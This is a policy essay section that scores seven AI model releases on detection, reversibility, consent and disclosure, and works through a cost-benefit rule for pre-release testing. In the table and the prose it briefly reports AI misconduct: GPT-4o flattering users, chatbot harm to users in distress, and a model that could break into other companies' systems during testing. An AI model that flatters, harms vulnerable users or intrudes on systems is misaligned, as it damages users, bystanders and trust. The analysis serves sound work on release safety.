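Van de Poel deliberately doesn't require a calculation showing that benefits exceed risks, because nobody knows enough about a truly new technology to do one. This is a fair criticism of the timing rule, since a developer can make almost any release look sensible by choosing a low enough p. But his conditions are also open to interpretation. A company in a hurry and a cautious regulator will disagree about which tests are "reasonable", and a rough estimate of costs is one of the few ways to settle the argument.

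### The cases compared

The table scores seven cases on each count from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), using rough judgments. For detection, 2 means it took days, 1 means weeks and 0 means months. GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are missing because nobody has linked serious harm to either release.

| Case | Detection | Reversibility | Who bore the harm | Consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, 2023 | 2: days | 2: a limit on turns largely stopped it | 1: users | 1: chose the product, not the risk | 0: a wrong denial about earlier tests |
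| GPT-4o's flattering update, 2025 | 2: three days | 1: rollback, but some had acted on its advice | 1: users | 0: OpenAI did not announce the change | 1: detailed account afterwards |
| GPT-4o and users in distress | 0: many months | 0: deaths, though the cause is disputed | 0: vulnerable users and families | 0: some were children | 1: partial figures after 17 months |
| Grok's image tool, 2025–26 | 2: visible at once | 0: some images outlasted removal | 0: people in photographs | 0: none | 0: outsiders measured the scale |
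| Claude Mythos Preview, limited release | 1: eight weeks to identify the patching backlog | 2: Anthropic could end access | 2: no harm reported | 2: partners agreed to take part | 2: main danger announced at the start |
| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use | 2: quickly, under monitoring | 1: rivals had seen the published method | 2: mostly OpenAI | 2: staff knew they were trying it out | 1: account afterwards |
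| Hugging Face break-in | 1: eight days, after missed signs in May | 0: no way to undo the intrusion | 0: another company and its customers | 0: none | 1: quick on its role, slow on the warnings |

Fast detection did not guarantee a good outcome. Anyone could see on the first day what Grok's image tool was doing, yet it has some of the lowest scores in the table. In the timing rule, t has to include the time a developer takes to act, and images that people had already copied continued to cause harm after that.

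The scores for reversibility, consent and who bore the harm tend to rise and fall together. A developer that chooses its first users can tell them what to expect, watch what happens and cut off their access. It can't do any of this for bystanders, who also can't punish it by cancelling a subscription, so it has less reason to test for harm to them. This is why having few outside users, or none as in the Hugging Face test, doesn't by itself make a test safe enough.

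That case also shows that the timing rule is wrong to assume testing is always harmless. A model that can break into other companies' systems might do damage during a test, so a longer test can be worse than a shorter one unless the developer contains the model properly.

The rule is clearest for Grok. Testing the image tool would have taken an afternoon, or about 0.03 weeks, and xAI took 2.3 weeks to block the worst requests. Even if xAI had thought the fault only 50% likely and the test 90% reliable, testing was worthwhile if a week's harm exceeded 3% of a week's benefit, which it probably did on any reasonable estimate.

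It is less clear whether testing GPT-4o's flattering update first would have been worth the delay. Suppose a three-day test would almost certainly have caught the flattery, but OpenAI had good reason to think the chance of such a fault was only one in ten. With a rollback after five days, the test would have been worthwhile if the fault did more than about six times as much harm in a week as the update did good. Users already had the previous version of GPT-4o, so the update's extra benefit was probably small, and the harm needed to justify the test may not have been large.

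Slow detection matters most in the case of users in distress. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests about 74 weeks after launching GPT-4o. If p and q were 0.1 and 0.6, as in the first example, a four-week test would have been worth the delay even if the weekly harm had been no greater than the weekly benefit. But this value of q may be too high, because people were not yet using chatbots for personal advice on the scale they later did, and a test in May 2024 might have missed much of the problem. A developer in that position would do better to follow a small group of consenting users for several months after launch than to delay the release for everyone by four weeks.

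These seven cases can't show how often releases go wrong. Most of them became well known because something went wrong, while dozens of uneventful releases attracted little attention. To estimate p, outsiders would need to know how many serious faults developers found after each release, including those the press never reported. Developers rarely publish that number, although only they could count most of those faults.
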